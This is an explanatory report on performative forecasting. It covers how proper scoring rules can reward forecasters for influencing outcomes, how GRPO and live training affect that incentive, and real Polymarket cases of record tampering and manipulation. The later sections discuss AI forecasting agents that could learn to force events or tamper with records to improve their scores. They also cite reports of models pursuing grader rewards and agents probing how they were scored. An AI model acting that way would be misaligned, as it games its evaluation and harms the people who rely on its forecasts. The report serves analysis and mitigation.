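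In *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points* (2022), an earlier version of the work, Treutlein, Hudson and colleagues prove that under every strictly proper scoring rule, the best-scoring fixed point for a yes-or-no event is either the lowest or the highest. If the rule treats yes and no symmetrically, as the Brier and log scores do, the fixed point furthest from 50% scores best. They worry about what this would mean for a very capable forecaster, since the most predictable futures may be ones in which people are dead or have lost control.

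An asymmetric scoring rule can favor one outcome. One example is equivalent to the negative Brier score plus one point if the event happens. This bonus is harmless when the forecaster can't influence the event, but otherwise it rewards the forecaster for making the event happen.

The newspaper could use this to protect the bank by adding a point to the forecaster's score if there is no run. The highest-scoring forecast is then about 2%, and the chance of a run is about 8%. The forecast is still wrong, though, and the newspaper has to know in advance which outcome is better, which is easy for a bank run but harder for an election.

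Some events have no fixed point. In an example from Boeken and colleagues, a government imposes social distancing if the forecast chance of a Covid-19 wave is above 50%. The wave always comes without distancing and never comes with it. Any forecast above 50% therefore makes the true probability 0%, and any other forecast makes it 100%. The best available Brier score is 0.25, from a forecast of exactly 50%, after which the wave is certain. Even a forecaster that understands the situation perfectly can't beat that score, which one that knows nothing can match by forecasting 50%.

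This requires a sudden jump in f. If f is continuous, there is always at least one fixed point. A forecaster that doesn't know exactly where the government's threshold lies faces a smoother f, because a slightly higher forecast only makes distancing slightly more likely. (Boeken and colleagues' own solution is to ask for a separate forecast for each possible response.)

### Why certainty can be worth more than accuracy

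The bank run gives the forecaster a choice of fixed points, but the incentive to misreport doesn't depend on having one. Suppose an event has a single fixed point, at 70%, and a fifth of any change in the forecast passes into the event's probability:

f(p) = 0.7 + 0.2(p − 0.7).

By the same algebra as for an ordinary forecast, the expected Brier score is

(p − f(p))² + f(p)(1 − f(p)).

The first term is the penalty for inaccuracy. The second term is the uncertainty that would remain even if the forecast were accurate, and it now changes with the forecast.

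| Published forecast | True probability after publication | Penalty for inaccuracy | Remaining uncertainty | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70.0% | 0 | 0.2100 | 0.2100 |
| 75% | 71.0% | 0.0016 | 0.2059 | 0.2075 |
| 76.7% | 71.3% | 0.0028 | 0.2045 | 0.2073 |
| 80% | 72.0% | 0.0064 | 0.2016 | 0.2080 |
| 90% | 74.0% | 0.0256 | 0.1924 | 0.2180 |

The forecast with the best expected score is about 76.7%, which is 5.3 points above the resulting true probability. A little exaggeration improves the score because the penalty for inaccuracy is the square of the error, which is tiny when the error is small. Raising the forecast from 70% to 71% raises the true probability to 70.2%, so the forecast is off by 0.8 points. This error adds 0.00006 to the expected penalty, but the part due to the remaining uncertainty falls by 0.0008, about twelve times as much. Each further point of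 exaggeration adds a larger penalty for inaccuracy, and beyond 76.7% that increase outweighs the reduction from lower uncertainty.

The forecaster also has a stake in the outcome. Once it has forecast 70%, its Brier score will be 0.40 better if the event happens than if it doesn't. Treutlein and colleagues compare the forecaster to a trader who owns many contracts that pay out if a candidate wins. If buying another contract makes the candidate more likely to win, the trader may pay slightly too much for it, because the purchase makes the other contracts more valuable.

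For the Brier score, setting the slope of the expected score to zero gives a simple condition for the best forecast, unless that forecast is 0% or 100%:

p − f(p) = α(p − 0.5),

where α is the share of a small change in the forecast that passes into the event. Here α is 0.2 and the forecast is 26.7 points above 50%, so the error is 5.3 points. At 50%, the forecaster scores 0.25 whatever happens, so it has no stake and no reason to exaggerate.

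If publishing a higher forecast makes the event less likely, α is negative, and the forecaster scores best by understating the probability. With a fixed point of 70% and α = −0.2, the best forecast is 67.1%, which makes the true probability 70.6%.

The log score gives a similar result. In the example with a fixed point of 70% and α = 0.2, the best forecast under the log score is about 75.2%, which makes the true probability 71.0%. But under the log score, a forecast of 0% or 100% is never best while the outcome is uncertain, whereas under the Brier score it can be. If the fixed point is 87.5%, the best forecast under the Brier score is 100%, and the event then happens 90% of the time. When more than half of any change in the forecast carries over to the event's probability, the best forecast under the Brier score is always 0% or 100%.

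A calibration check could detect this kind of exaggeration, because events that the forecaster gives a 76.7% chance would happen only 71.3% of the time. It would not detect that a forecaster had chosen to predict a 90% chance of a bank run instead of a 10% chance, because both forecasts are perfectly calibrated.

### How wrong the best forecast can be

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that these examples are typical. For any strictly proper scoring rule and any fixed point strictly between 0% and 100%, the world can respond to forecasts in a way that makes this the only fixed point while another forecast scores better. They also prove that if f is a smooth function drawn at random from a broad enough family, the probability that the best forecast is a fixed point strictly between 0% and 100% is zero.

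The reason is that a tiny departure from a fixed point costs almost nothing in accuracy. The fixed point can therefore be best only if a tiny departure also brings no gain. That requires either that the forecast has exactly zero influence at that point or that the forecaster has exactly zero stake in the outcome, and either would be a coincidence. (A forecast of 0% or 100% can be both accurate and best. If announcing a bank run makes it certain, for instance, the announcement gets a perfect score.)

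The theorem does not imply that the errors are large. For differentiable f and a smooth enough scoring rule, Oesterheld and colleagues prove an upper limit:

error ≤ influence × stake / curvature.

In the paper's notation, the bound is ‖p − f(p)‖ ≤ ‖Df(p)‖ · ‖g(p)‖ / γ, where p is the forecast and f(p) is the true probability that results from it. Df(p) measures how strongly the forecast moves the probabilities, g(p) measures how much the score depends on what happens, and γ measures how sharply the rule penalizes inaccuracy. For a yes-or-no forecast under the Brier score, the error is at most α/2, where α is the fraction of any change in the forecast that passes into the event's probability. With α = 0.2, the limit is 10 percentage points, which is the error in the example where a forecast of 100% leads to a true probability of 90%. Under the log score, the limit is about 0.22α, or 4.5 points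 for the same α. With α = 0.01, the Brier limit is half a point, which hardly anyone would notice.

When α is below 1, the distance between the best-scoring forecast and the fixed point is also limited, but this limit becomes useless as α approaches 1. Suppose the fixed point is 80%, and each percentage point the forecast drops below that lowers the event's true probability by 0.97 points. A forecast of 0% then makes the true probability 2.4%, so the forecast is nearly accurate. Its expected Brier score is 0.024, compared with 0.16 for the accurate forecast of 80% (lower is better). The forecaster gets a much better score by making an event unlikely when it would probably have happened under the accurate forecast.

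#### Special rules for two outcomes

For yes-or-no events, Oesterheld and colleagues show that an organizer can make the error as small as desired, provided that there is a known limit on α. Their solution is an exponential scoring rule. In a simplified form, where higher is better, it pays

e^(Kp)(1/K + 1 − p)

if the event happens and

e^(Kp)(1/K − p)

if it doesn't. The organizer chooses K. Under this rule, the punishment for inaccuracy grows in step with the forecaster's stake, so the error is at most α/K for every forecast. With α = 0.2 and K = 20, it is at most one point.

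However, the size of the rewards varies enormously. With K = 20, the penalty for overstating a probability of 75% is about 22,000 times the penalty for overstating a probability of 25% by the same amount. A person might have millions of dollars at stake on one forecast and a few cents on another. A model trained on this rule would get almost all of its feedback from events with high probabilities and might learn very little about the rest. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule that guarantees a small error has stakes that vary exponentially, and that the variation grows as the organizer demands more accuracy or allows for more influence.

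The exponential rule also strongly favors high fixed points. For the bank run, with K = 20, the best forecast is about 95%. This is more accurate than the best forecast under the Brier score, but it leaves depositors facing a true chance of a run of about 93%. The mirror image of the rule favors low fixed points, with a best forecast of about 8% and a true chance of about 9%.

#### Three or more outcomes

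With three or more possible outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small for every way the outcome might respond to the forecast, even when the strength of that response is fixed. A yes-or-no forecast can only move up or down, so a rule can raise the penalties fast enough in the one direction where exaggeration would improve the expected score. With three outcomes, any scoring rule has sets of forecasts that would all earn the same expected score if they were accurate. The proof constructs a case in which moving the forecast along such a set shifts the true probabilities toward ones that score better, so the forecaster gains by moving the forecast away from the truth.

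When a forecast only weakly influences the outcome, the unavoidable error is at least proportional to that influence. The proven lower bound is only about 1.3% of the influence, so the theorem rules out a perfect scoring rule but does not show that every rule must perform badly. The true minimum error may be higher than this bound.

#### The simulations

Oesterheld and colleagues generated 1,000 random worlds with five possible outcomes and calculated the best-scoring forecast in each under the Brier score. They dropped 52 worlds because the calculation took more than two minutes, which left 948. The error, measured as the straight-line distance between the forecast and the true probabilities, averaged 0.100, and the middle half of the errors lay between 0.042 and 0.138. Overstating one outcome by 7 percentage points and understating another by 7 gives an error of about 0.1. The best-scoring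 forecasts were on average 0.152 away from the fixed point.

The figures show that the incentive can cause substantial errors when forecasts strongly affect outcomes, but they are of limited use for judging ordinary forecasting. In these simulated worlds, forecasting one outcome with certainty instead of another replaces the outcomes' probabilities with an unrelated random set. Few real forecasters have that much power. The simulations also calculate what a perfectly informed forecaster should do, without training a model.

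### When training rewards influence

These results all concern a forecaster that takes its influence into account and picks the forecast with the best expected score. Oesterheld and colleagues call that forecast *performatively optimal*. A forecast is *performatively stable* if it scores at least as well on the outcomes it produces as any other forecast would have. Under a strictly proper scoring rule, the stable forecasts are exactly the fixed points. Whether a model learns to make optimal or stable forecasts depends on how developers train it.

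Most outcome-based training, including that of Ye and colleagues, has used events that were already over, so it couldn't reward a model for influencing them. The resulting model might still misjudge events once people start reading its forecasts, because its forecasts had no effect on outcomes during training.

A developer can correct this by repeatedly retraining the model on what happened after publication. In the example with a fixed point of 70% and α = 0.2, suppose the model first forecasts 50%. The event then happens 66% of the time, so the retrained model forecasts 66%. The event then happens 69.2% of the time, and 69.8% after the next round. The forecasts approach 70% rather than 76.7% because each round of training treats the recorded outcomes as given and only fits the model to them.

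In the bank run example, retraining ends at a forecast of 10% if the first forecast is below 60%, and at 90% if it is above 60%. The bank can therefore reach the worse outcome by accident, even though the model's forecasts aren't selected to bring that outcome about for a better score. In the Covid-19 example, retraining never settles because a forecast of a wave prevents the wave, so the next model forecasts no wave, and a wave then occurs.

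Small adjustments after each event also tend to move forecasts toward fixed points, if the developer adjusts the stated probability directly in whichever direction would have improved the score on the recorded outcome. If a model says 76.7% when the true probability is 71.3%, these adjustments lower its forecast on average. Oesterheld and colleagues show that such updates lead to fixed points under suitable conditions.

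They warn that reinforcement learning can be different. Policy-gradient methods, such as GRPO, try various forecasts and reinforce those that score well. If a forecast scores well partly because it influenced the event, training reinforces that influence too, and the model moves toward the performatively optimal forecast.

But this depends on whether the forecasts being compared each have their own outcome. The next table gives expected Brier scores for two forecasts in the same example, depending on which one the developer publishes.

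| Published forecast | True probability | Score of the 70% forecast | Score of the 76.7% forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70.0% | 0.2100 | 0.2144 |
| 76.7% | 71.3% | 0.2047 | 0.2073 |

Suppose the developer publishes 70% for half of a large set of such events and 76.7% for the other half. If the developer scores each forecast only on its own half, the exaggerated forecast scores better, at 0.2073 against 0.2100. If the developer instead scores both forecasts on every event, the 70% forecast scores better whichever one was published, because it benefits just as much from the added certainty and is closer to the true probability.

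GRPO makes the second kind of comparison. All the forecasts in a group share one real outcome, so they all benefit from any influence on it, and subtracting the group's average reward removes that benefit. The remaining reward pushes the model's typical forecast toward f(p), much as retraining does, at least if the sampled forecasts are spread fairly evenly around their average and GRPO's rescaling of rewards doesn't distort the result. This follows from the arithmetic, but nobody has tested it on a model whose forecasts influence events.

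The protection disappears if each sampled forecast gets its own outcome. This could happen in a simulated market, where the developer can rerun the same day with a different forecast, or when a developer runs several versions of a model on separate live questions and keeps the one with the best score. Oesterheld and colleagues describe a similar problem with automated searches for better training methods. A search that selects methods by their total score favors those that lead models to influence outcomes, even if each individual update doesn't account for that influence.

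### FutureWorld and live training

Developers have started to train models on events that haven't happened yet. *FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang et al., 2026) describes a system that collects candidate questions from 72 websites every day and keeps 500. At 8 p.m., a model searches the web and makes four forecasts for each question. The following evening, the system looks up the outcomes, calculates negative Brier scores for the stored forecasts, and updates the model with GRPO.

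On average, 35.65% of the questions had no available answer by then, and the system dropped them. That left about 320 questions and 1,300 scored forecasts a day. After eight days, three small open models had become more accurate and better calibrated. Han and colleagues say live training keeps answers from leaking into the questions and lets models practice searching for current information.

Live training makes it possible for a forecast to influence the outcome, because the model makes it before the outcome is settled. In FutureWorld as Han and colleagues describe it, though, this influence must be practically zero, because the system stores the forecasts and trains on them without showing them to the people involved in the events. The model's web searches do reach the outside world, but they don't affect outcomes such as tomorrow's high temperature in Dallas, one of the sample topics.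 Even if a forecast did influence the outcome, GRPO would give it little or no credit for doing so, because all four forecasts share the same outcome.

Suppose a developer did publish the forecasts and gave each one its own outcomes. The model would still have to detect the benefit of exaggerating among the random ups and downs of its scores. If p* is the fixed point and α is positive but small, the best forecast improves the expected Brier score by

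α²(p* − 0.5)² / (1 − 2α).

With a fixed point of 70% and α = 0.2, the benefit is 0.0027. The score on a single event has a standard deviation of 0.18, so the developer would need about 4,700 events just to make the random error in the average score as small as the benefit. At 320 questions a day, that would take about two weeks.

Because the benefit depends on the square of α, it shrinks fast as influence weakens. If α is 0.01, the benefit is 0.000004, and the same calculation gives about two billion events. A model is therefore unlikely to learn by trial and error to exploit the weak influence that most published forecasts probably have. It might learn to exploit strong influence on a particular kind of event, such as bank runs, if many of its training questions were about such events.

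Having many independent forecasters also weakens the incentive. Oesterheld and colleagues consider a market whose combined forecast influences the event, while each trader's score depends only on that trader's own forecast. If α is 0.2 for the combined forecast and a trader has a 5% weight in it, a change in that trader's forecast shifts the event's probability by only a hundredth as much. Under the Brier score, the trader's best forecast is then off by at most half a percentage point. If every trader has a small weight, the market's forecast is close to a fixed point. The result assumes that traders choose their forecasts separately, so it doesn't cover many copies of one model that coordinate their forecasts.

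But a capable model might not need trial and error. It could understand from general knowledge that people will read its forecast, and work out that a more confident number would score better. Whether it acted on this would depend on what it had learned to pursue. Højmark and colleagues' results with o3 show that reinforcement learning on other tasks can make a model more inclined to do what it believes its grader rewards. Oesterheld and colleagues also caution that a model may pursue a different objective on new predictions than the one its training rewarded. Training only on past events removes the direct reward for influencing outcomes, but a model might still work out that doing so would improve its score, and act on that.

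So far, the evidence that forecasters would exploit their influence consists of theorems and calculations. No published experiment shows a trained forecasting model skewing its forecasts to make events more predictable. For people, the closest thing to evidence is a commenter's guess, under Treutlein and colleagues' post, that overconfidence may have a similar origin, since confidence can help people succeed. But overconfidence has many other possible causes.

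A developer that publishes forecasts can check how much they influence events. It could withhold a random half and, among events with similar forecasts, compare how often the events happen in each half. With 1,000 events in each half and probabilities around 70%, the standard error of the difference would be about 2 percentage points. The test would detect a shift of 5 or 6 points fairly reliably, but it would usually miss a shift of 1 point.

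## Acting on the event or on the record of it

Some forecasters can affect the outcomes used to score them. An employee who forecasts when a product will ship may be able to delay it, and someone who forecasts the temperature at an airport may be able to heat the thermometer. Delaying the product changes the event and breaks assumption 4, while heating the thermometer changes only the record and breaks assumption 2. The score is computed only from the forecast and the recorded outcome, so either kind of interference can improve it by the same amount. People with bets on prediction markets appear to have tried both. Nobody has reported a forecasting model doing either.

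### What it is worth to force an outcome

An honest forecaster who gives an event probability p expects a Brier score of p(1 − p). A forecaster that forces the outcome and then forecasts it with certainty gets a perfect score of zero, which is lower by 0.25 at even odds, 0.21 at 70% and about 0.05 at 95%.

If an event has a 70% chance, making it certain and making it impossible both improve the expected score by 0.21. Partial interference also helps if it makes the outcome more predictable. Raising the chance from 70% to 80% improves the expected score by 0.05, while lowering it to 60% worsens the score by 0.03, because 60% is closer to a coin flip. A proper scoring rule therefore rewards a forecaster both for learning more about the world and for making outcomes more predictable.

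A forecaster that can influence an event will usually push it toward whichever outcome is easier to guarantee. If it can watch the event unfold, it has to intervene only when the other outcome is about to happen. For an event with a 95% chance of happening, it would have to intervene 5% of the time to guarantee a yes and 95% of the time to guarantee a no.

Changing the outcome has a different value once the forecaster has committed to a number. If it gave yes a probability of q and then turns a no into a yes, its Brier score improves from q² to (1 − q)², a gain of 2q − 1. The gain is 0 at 50%, 0.40 at 70% and 0.90 at 95%. So a forecaster that interferes to rescue a forecast gains most when it was confident and about to be wrong, whereas one that plans its interference before forecasting gains most on toss-ups.

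A bettor has a stake in one side only. The table assumes contracts that pay $1 and cost exactly what the probabilities imply.

| Probability of the event | Brier saving from forcing either outcome | Gain per yes contract from forcing a yes | Gain per no contract from forcing a no |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.0475 | 95 cents | 5 cents |
| 30% | 0.21 | 70 cents | 30 cents |
| 50% | 0.25 | 50 cents | 50 cents |
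| 95% | 0.0475 | 5 cents | 95 cents |

The bettor earns most by causing an event that nobody expected, and can multiply the gain by buying more contracts, as long as other people will sell them. A forecaster gets one score per question, and it gains no more by causing an unlikely event than by preventing it. But if a contest scores forecasters relative to the crowd, they gain more by causing unlikely events, as bettors do. If the crowd's forecast is 5%, a forecaster that gives 100% and causes the event beats the crowd's Brier score by 0.90, whereas one that gives 0% and prevents the event beats it by 0.0025.

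### Schemes that do not pay for sabotage

A company that runs an internal forecasting contest on its own product launch may give its employees a reason to sabotage the launch. *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions* (Shi, Conitzer and Guo, 2009) works out which proper scoring rules avoid this and calls them *principal-aligned*, where the principal is whoever pays for the forecasts.

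For a yes-or-no event where the principal prefers a yes, the condition is that an honest forecaster's expected score never gets worse as the event becomes more likely. The Brier score doesn't meet this condition when the probability is below 50%. An employee who gives the launch a 30% chance can improve their expected score by 0.21 by preventing it and forecasting 0%. The company can add a bonus for the good outcome, as the newspaper could for the bank. With one extra point if the launch happens, the negative Brier score (higher is better) has an honest expected value of p − p(1 − p), or p². The employee now expects 0.09 from honest forecasting and 0 from sabotage. A bonus of half a point would be too small, because the employee would still gain 0.06 from sabotage.

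The bonus is also expensive. Shi and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, a principal-aligned scheme with n forecasters costs the principal on the order of n times as much as one that isn't principal-aligned. The cost grows because every employee who could sabotage the launch needs a stake in its success, whereas an ordinary market can pay once for what its traders jointly know. With 50 employees, the company might pay about 50 times as much. Shi and colleagues find a similar cost when the principal's preferences are uncertain or the forecasters can take only some actions.

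Such a scheme also depends on an honest record. *Designing Markets for Daily Deals* (2013) describes a principal who merely observes a state of the world and pays accordingly. An employee who backdates the shipping log would earn the same launch bonus as one who ships the product on time. Forecasters may also care about something other than their score. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) deals with experts who have a stake in the decision their forecasts inform, and a rule that offsets only the incentive created by the score won't offset that stake.

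### The front-line map, the airport thermometer and the war reporter

On November 15, 2025, Polymarket traders were betting on whether Russia would capture the Ukrainian town of Myrnohrad by the end of the day. The contract relied on a map drawn by the Institute for the Study of War, a Washington think tank. 404 Media's *'Unauthorized' Edit to Ukraine's Frontline Maps Point to Polymarket's War Betting* first reported that someone edited the map to show a Russian advance that had not happened, and that the advance disappeared from the map after the contract resolved.

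Traders had put $1.3 million into the market, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Think tanker altered Ukraine war map before big Polymarket payout*, and some stood to make as much as 33,000%. That return means they had paid about 0.3 cents for each contract that paid out $1. A forecaster who had given the capture a 0.3% chance would have been right about the war but received a Brier score of 0.99, almost the worst possible.

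The institute confirmed on November 17 that the edit was unauthorized. The next day it removed a researcher's name from its maps and website, and an unnamed source told Responsible Statecraft that the institute had fired him. The institute hasn't said why the edit was made or whether anyone on its staff had a bet, so the edit's timing is the evidence for a motive. It also said it had never agreed to its maps being used to settle bets.

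People can interfere with physical measurements in the same way. Polymarket used a thermometer at Charles de Gaulle airport to settle bets on the day's highest temperature in Paris. On the evening of April 15, 2026, the reading rose from 16.9°C to 21.9°C in 12 minutes. It had jumped similarly on April 6, and each spike set that day's high. Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026) reports that bets on those two days totaled about $1.4 million and that each day drew more than double the usual volume. One trader made over $21,000 on the second spike. Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim (2026), in *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets*, report a $14,000 win on the first.

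France's weather service inspected the station and filed a police complaint for tampering. Members of a weather forum suggested that somebody had used a battery-powered hairdryer, but nobody had confirmed the cause when the service filed its complaint. The airport also needs those readings for safety. The Spokesman-Review's *France investigates temperature spikes that led to big payouts on Polymarket* explains that they are used to calculate takeoff distance and climb rate. A bettor's payoff doesn't include the harm to pilots, and neither would a Brier score.

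Gamblers can also pressure the person who writes the record. On March 10, 2026, Emanuel Fabian of The Times of Israel reported that an Iranian missile had hit open ground near Jerusalem, hurting nobody. A Polymarket contract on whether Iran would strike Israel that day counted a missile that landed but not fragments of an intercepted one. People who had bet on "no" therefore demanded that he change his report to say that fragments had fallen, Fabian said in an NPR interview carried by KWIT (2026). The sum at stake was $14 million, according to CTech's *How a $14 million Polymarket bet turned an Israeli war reporter*. *Gamblers trying to win a bet on Polymarket* (Fabian, 2026) describes the death threats he received, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quotes one message that gave him 90 minutes to change the story. He briefly considered changing it, then refused. Polymarket banned the accounts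 involved and said it would give their details to the authorities, according to NDTV's *Israeli Journalist Gets Death Threats After Reporting Missile Strike*.

In each of these cases, the record was much easier to change than the event. Editing a map once takes less effort than capturing a town, and the edit produced the same payout on Polymarket as a capture would have.

### Fake polls aimed at other traders

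A trader can also profit by misleading other traders, without affecting the outcome. In July 2017, an unknown outfit called Delphi Analytica published a poll in which the musician Kid Rock led Senator Debbie Stabenow of Michigan by 30% to 26%. On PredictIt, a small US market for political bets, the price of a Stabenow win fell from 78 to 63 cents and finished the day at 70. Yeargain (2020) recounts in *Fake Polls, Real Consequences* that the analyst Harry Enten found no methodology or named leadership behind the poll and concluded that it might never have been conducted. Similar outfits published polls on at least six other elections.

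Someone who knew that the poll was fake could have bought at 63 cents and sold at 70 on the same day. A forecaster scored relative to the crowd could gain too. If the true chance was 78% and the crowd had fallen to 63%, a forecaster who stayed at 78% would expect to beat the crowd's Brier score by 0.0225 without any new information about Michigan. The evidence of intent comes from chatroom remarks and a source who told Enten that the pollsters wanted to move the betting market. Metro Times (2017) reports that a spokesman for Delphi denied this intent.

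A fake poll doesn't prove that its creator bet on the race. In August 2026, a 21-year-old released invented polls on several races under the name of a fake company, Median Strategies. One poll favored Karen Bass for mayor of Los Angeles. Michigan Public's *What a fake poll reveals about worries around prediction markets* (2026) reports that he called the polls a social experiment, that Kalshi found no bets by him on those races, and that he appeared to have no account on Polymarket.

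Kalshi said its markets had barely reacted. On Polymarket, however, the price of a Bass win rose from 61 cents the day before the poll to a peak of 70, according to The American Prospect. Kalshi also points to a trader who put more than a million dollars on another Los Angeles candidate and moved the odds for only nine seconds. That is good evidence that other traders correct a price moved by money alone. It is weaker evidence that they correct a price moved by false information, because the information can mislead those traders as well.

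### Five-minute Bitcoin contracts

If somebody manipulates an outcome at the last moment, traders in a prediction market have no time to correct it, and the contract pays out on the distorted value. Earlier studies of these markets raised fairly little concern about manipulation, but they covered only attempts to push the price of a contract. Prices distorted in that way tended to recover quickly and gave informed traders a chance to profit.

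Dai, Jia and Yu (2026), in *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, found strong signs of manipulation in a Polymarket contract launched on February 12, 2026. The contract paid $1 if the price of Bitcoin was at least as high at the end of a five-minute window as at the start. Polymarket took the price from Chainlink, a service that combines prices from many exchanges. A trader who held yes contracts could buy Bitcoin in the last few seconds to raise the price to at least its starting level and collect the payout.

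Suppose a trader holds 20,000 contracts, which pay $20,000 in total if they win. Buying Bitcoin quickly and selling it afterwards might lose $2,000. This is still profitable on average if it raises the chance of winning by more than 10 percentage points, which a small price change can do when the price is very close to the contract's threshold.

The researchers, from Stanford and Singapore Management University, looked at orders on Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange, before and after the launch. Net buying or selling in the last ten seconds of each window rose by about 50%. The rise was 3.9 times as large in the roughly 6% of windows where the contract was priced near even just before the close, when a push is most likely to matter. About a quarter of the price movement in those windows reversed within ten seconds, though a price moved by real news would have no particular reason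 to reverse.

They then picked out the tenth of windows with the most unusual last-second trading, about 1,600 of them. Where the market had given one side a 90% to 100% chance, that side lost 34% of the time if the late trading went against it, compared with 1% in normal windows. This gap alone doesn't show manipulation, since a large late trade would overturn more outcomes whatever the motive behind it. But it does count against the most natural innocent explanation, that traders were hedging their contracts, because a contract that is almost sure to win hardly responds to the price of Bitcoin and so leaves very little to hedge.

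Polymarket records every trade on a public blockchain, so Dai and colleagues could also estimate who gained. They identified 821 accounts out of about 243,000 as likely manipulators. Over two months, these accounts made $8.2 million in the suspicious windows and broke even in the rest, while ordinary traders lost $7.6 million in the same windows. The researchers picked the accounts by their profits, not by their Bitcoin trades, so the group probably includes some people who were just lucky.

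The best evidence comes from changes in the contract. Polymarket's fifteen-minute version used the same settlement rule, but last-second trading there rose by only about 7%, with no detectable effect on the price. And in August 2026, a few weeks after Bloomberg reported on the study, Polymarket began to settle on an average price, which from August 14 covered the last 60 seconds. A push in the last ten seconds then moves the settlement price only a sixth as much. The suspicious pattern largely disappeared, and late trades against the favored side stopped winning more often than usual. Profits collapsed as well: accounts that had made $7.4 million in the suspicious windows over the 79 days before the change made $8,000 over the next 79. (Some of that drop would have happened anyway, because accounts chosen for past luck don't stay lucky. The change in who won the contracts is more convincing.)

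### What exchanges and regulators changed

Averaging is the only recent remedy with a measured effect. It works because it makes interference harder, and using several weather stations could similarly help protect temperature readings. On April 19, Polymarket instead moved its Paris bets to the thermometer at another airport, Le Bourget.

Other rules restrict who can bet. Michigan Public lists the former congressman George Santos among the insiders caught trading on these markets. He bet that he would not attend the State of the Union address, a bet he could win by staying home. Kalshi now bars political staff from betting on their own races and says it has blocked dozens of attempts to trade on inside information.

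US law already required exchanges to list only contracts that are "not readily susceptible to manipulation". On December 4, 2026, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates these exchanges, approved a rule for deciding when contracts related to terrorism, assassination, war or gaming are against the public interest. The Block's *CFTC moves to cement sports betting oversight with public interest rule* (2026) reports that the rule takes effect in 60 days and that the commission proposed another rule the same week against fraud and dishonest markets. The public interest rule could keep contracts like those on Myrnohrad and the missile off US exchanges, but it doesn't cover contracts on weather or Bitcoin. France went further in July, when its gambling regulator ordered internet providers to block Polymarket (Mamudi, 2026, *France blocks Polymarket citing weak integrity*).

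### Forecasting agents with tools and money

An AI agent is a model that can take actions, such as running programs, sending messages or making payments. Several conditions would have to hold for outcome-based training to teach such an agent to interfere with an event or its record.

The agent needs some way to change the event or its record. In most training so far, the event is already over, so the agent can't change it. It might still change the record if it can run programs on a computer where the developer keeps the answers. With live questions, an agent that can post, pay or trade may also be able to influence the event, while one that can only search and read has almost no way to do so.

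The agent also has to try interference at some point during training, and this is probably the hardest condition to meet by accident. To gain from tampering with the Paris thermometer, it would have to find out which station counts, get somebody to heat it, and then forecast the higher temperature. Random variation in a model's output will rarely produce all of these steps together. But a capable model could plan them, particularly if other training had already taught it to pursue whatever its grader rewards.

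Finally, training has to credit the agent for influencing the event. GRPO gives little or no credit for influence through a published forecast, because all the forecasts in a group share one outcome and benefit equally. But when the model interferes using tools, it can take that into account in the same attempt's forecast. Suppose an event has a 70% chance and the model makes four attempts. Three of them forecast 70%. In the fourth, the model forces the event and forecasts 100%. That attempt's Brier score is 0 and the others score 0.09, so its reward is 0.0675 above the group's average. If the model had forecast 100% without interfering, the attempt's reward would have been 0.0675 below the average in expectation. Training would therefore reinforce interfering and forecasting 100% together.

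The benefit of forcing an event would also show up quickly despite random outcomes. In the earlier 70% example, forcing the event gains 0.21, which is more than the typical random variation in a single score. Exaggerating the published forecast gained only 0.0027, which would take thousands of events to detect. The gain from forcing an event is the same whether the event is a war or an afternoon's temperature, so an agent trained on the Brier score would do best by forcing outcomes that are easy to change and that few people watch.

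Agents that trade for profit may be more likely to learn manipulation than agents trained on a Brier score. The Bitcoin scheme required only two ordinary trades, the result came within five minutes, and the contract ran 288 times a day. An agent rewarded for its total profit, with access to both markets, could have discovered by trial and error, without any concept of manipulation, that buying Bitcoin just before the close is profitable when it holds yes contracts. Programs may well have placed many of the suspicious orders, since the orders arrived in the last seconds of windows that ran around the clock, but the blockchain data don't show whether any of them had learned the scheme on its own.

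No published study or incident report describes a forecasting agent that tampered with an event or a data source to improve its score. The nearest finding comes from outside forecasting. METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that agents under evaluation had tried to learn how they were being scored.

A developer can prevent much of this by choosing suitable tools and questions. The developer can store answers on a machine that the agent can't write to, and can limit the agent to read-only tools during live training. If the agent can do more than read, questions that depend on a single thermometer, map or reporter are poor training material. If the agent trades, the developer can stop it from buying or selling the asset on which its own contracts settle.

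## Scoring rules designed to remove the incentive to influence outcomes

Several researchers have designed scoring rules under which a forecaster should gain nothing by influencing events through its forecasts. Each rule comes with a proof that relies on new assumptions. The experiments so far have used small networks or simulated data, and none has tested a rule on a language model.

### A forecaster that steers the decision

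Influence is hardest to avoid when the forecast serves as advice. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) describes an intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients whose forecast chance of dying is above 70%. For one type of patient, the true chance is 90% without extra care and 20% with it. Any forecast above 70% is therefore much too high, because it leads to extra care. Under the Brier score, where lower is better, the forecast that scores best is exactly 70%. The patient then gets no extra care, and the expected score is 0.13, compared with at least 0.41 for any higher forecast.

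The hospital could instead ask for two forecasts of the patient's chance of death, one with care and one without, and score whichever applies. The honest forecasts are 20% with care and 90% without. Given these, the hospital provides care, and the forecaster's expected score is 0.16. But suppose it forecasts 95% with care and 90% without. Care now looks harmful, so the hospital withholds it. The forecaster's expected score improves to 0.09, because the outcome is easier to predict when the chance of death is 90% than when it is 20%. No patient gets care, so nobody can check the false 95%, and the forecasts that are scored are perfectly calibrated.

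Othman and Sandholm described this problem in 2010, with two options that had a 50% and a 25% chance of success. As Hudson recounts, they proved that if a decision maker always takes the option that looks best to a single forecaster, no *symmetric* scoring rule guarantees that it will take the option that really is best. A symmetric rule treats all outcomes alike, so it doesn't pay more for a survival than for a death. (Metaculus's paired questions about rain escape the problem, because no forecast can change whether it rains today.)

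A related incentive appears in *decision markets*, which the economist Robin Hanson proposed. Traders bet on what would follow from each option, the decision maker takes the option with the best forecast, and the organizer cancels the bets on the others. In *Decision Markets with Good Incentives*, Chen, Kash and colleagues (2011) imagine a manager choosing between two software developers. The market gives developer A a 60% chance of finishing on time and developer B an 80% chance. A trader knows that A's chance is really 70% and agrees with the market about B. Since the market pays for improvements on the previous forecast, this trader can profit only if the manager hires A. The trader can therefore gain by raising A's forecast to 70% and pushing B's below that, so that the manager hires the worse developer.

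### Choosing at random

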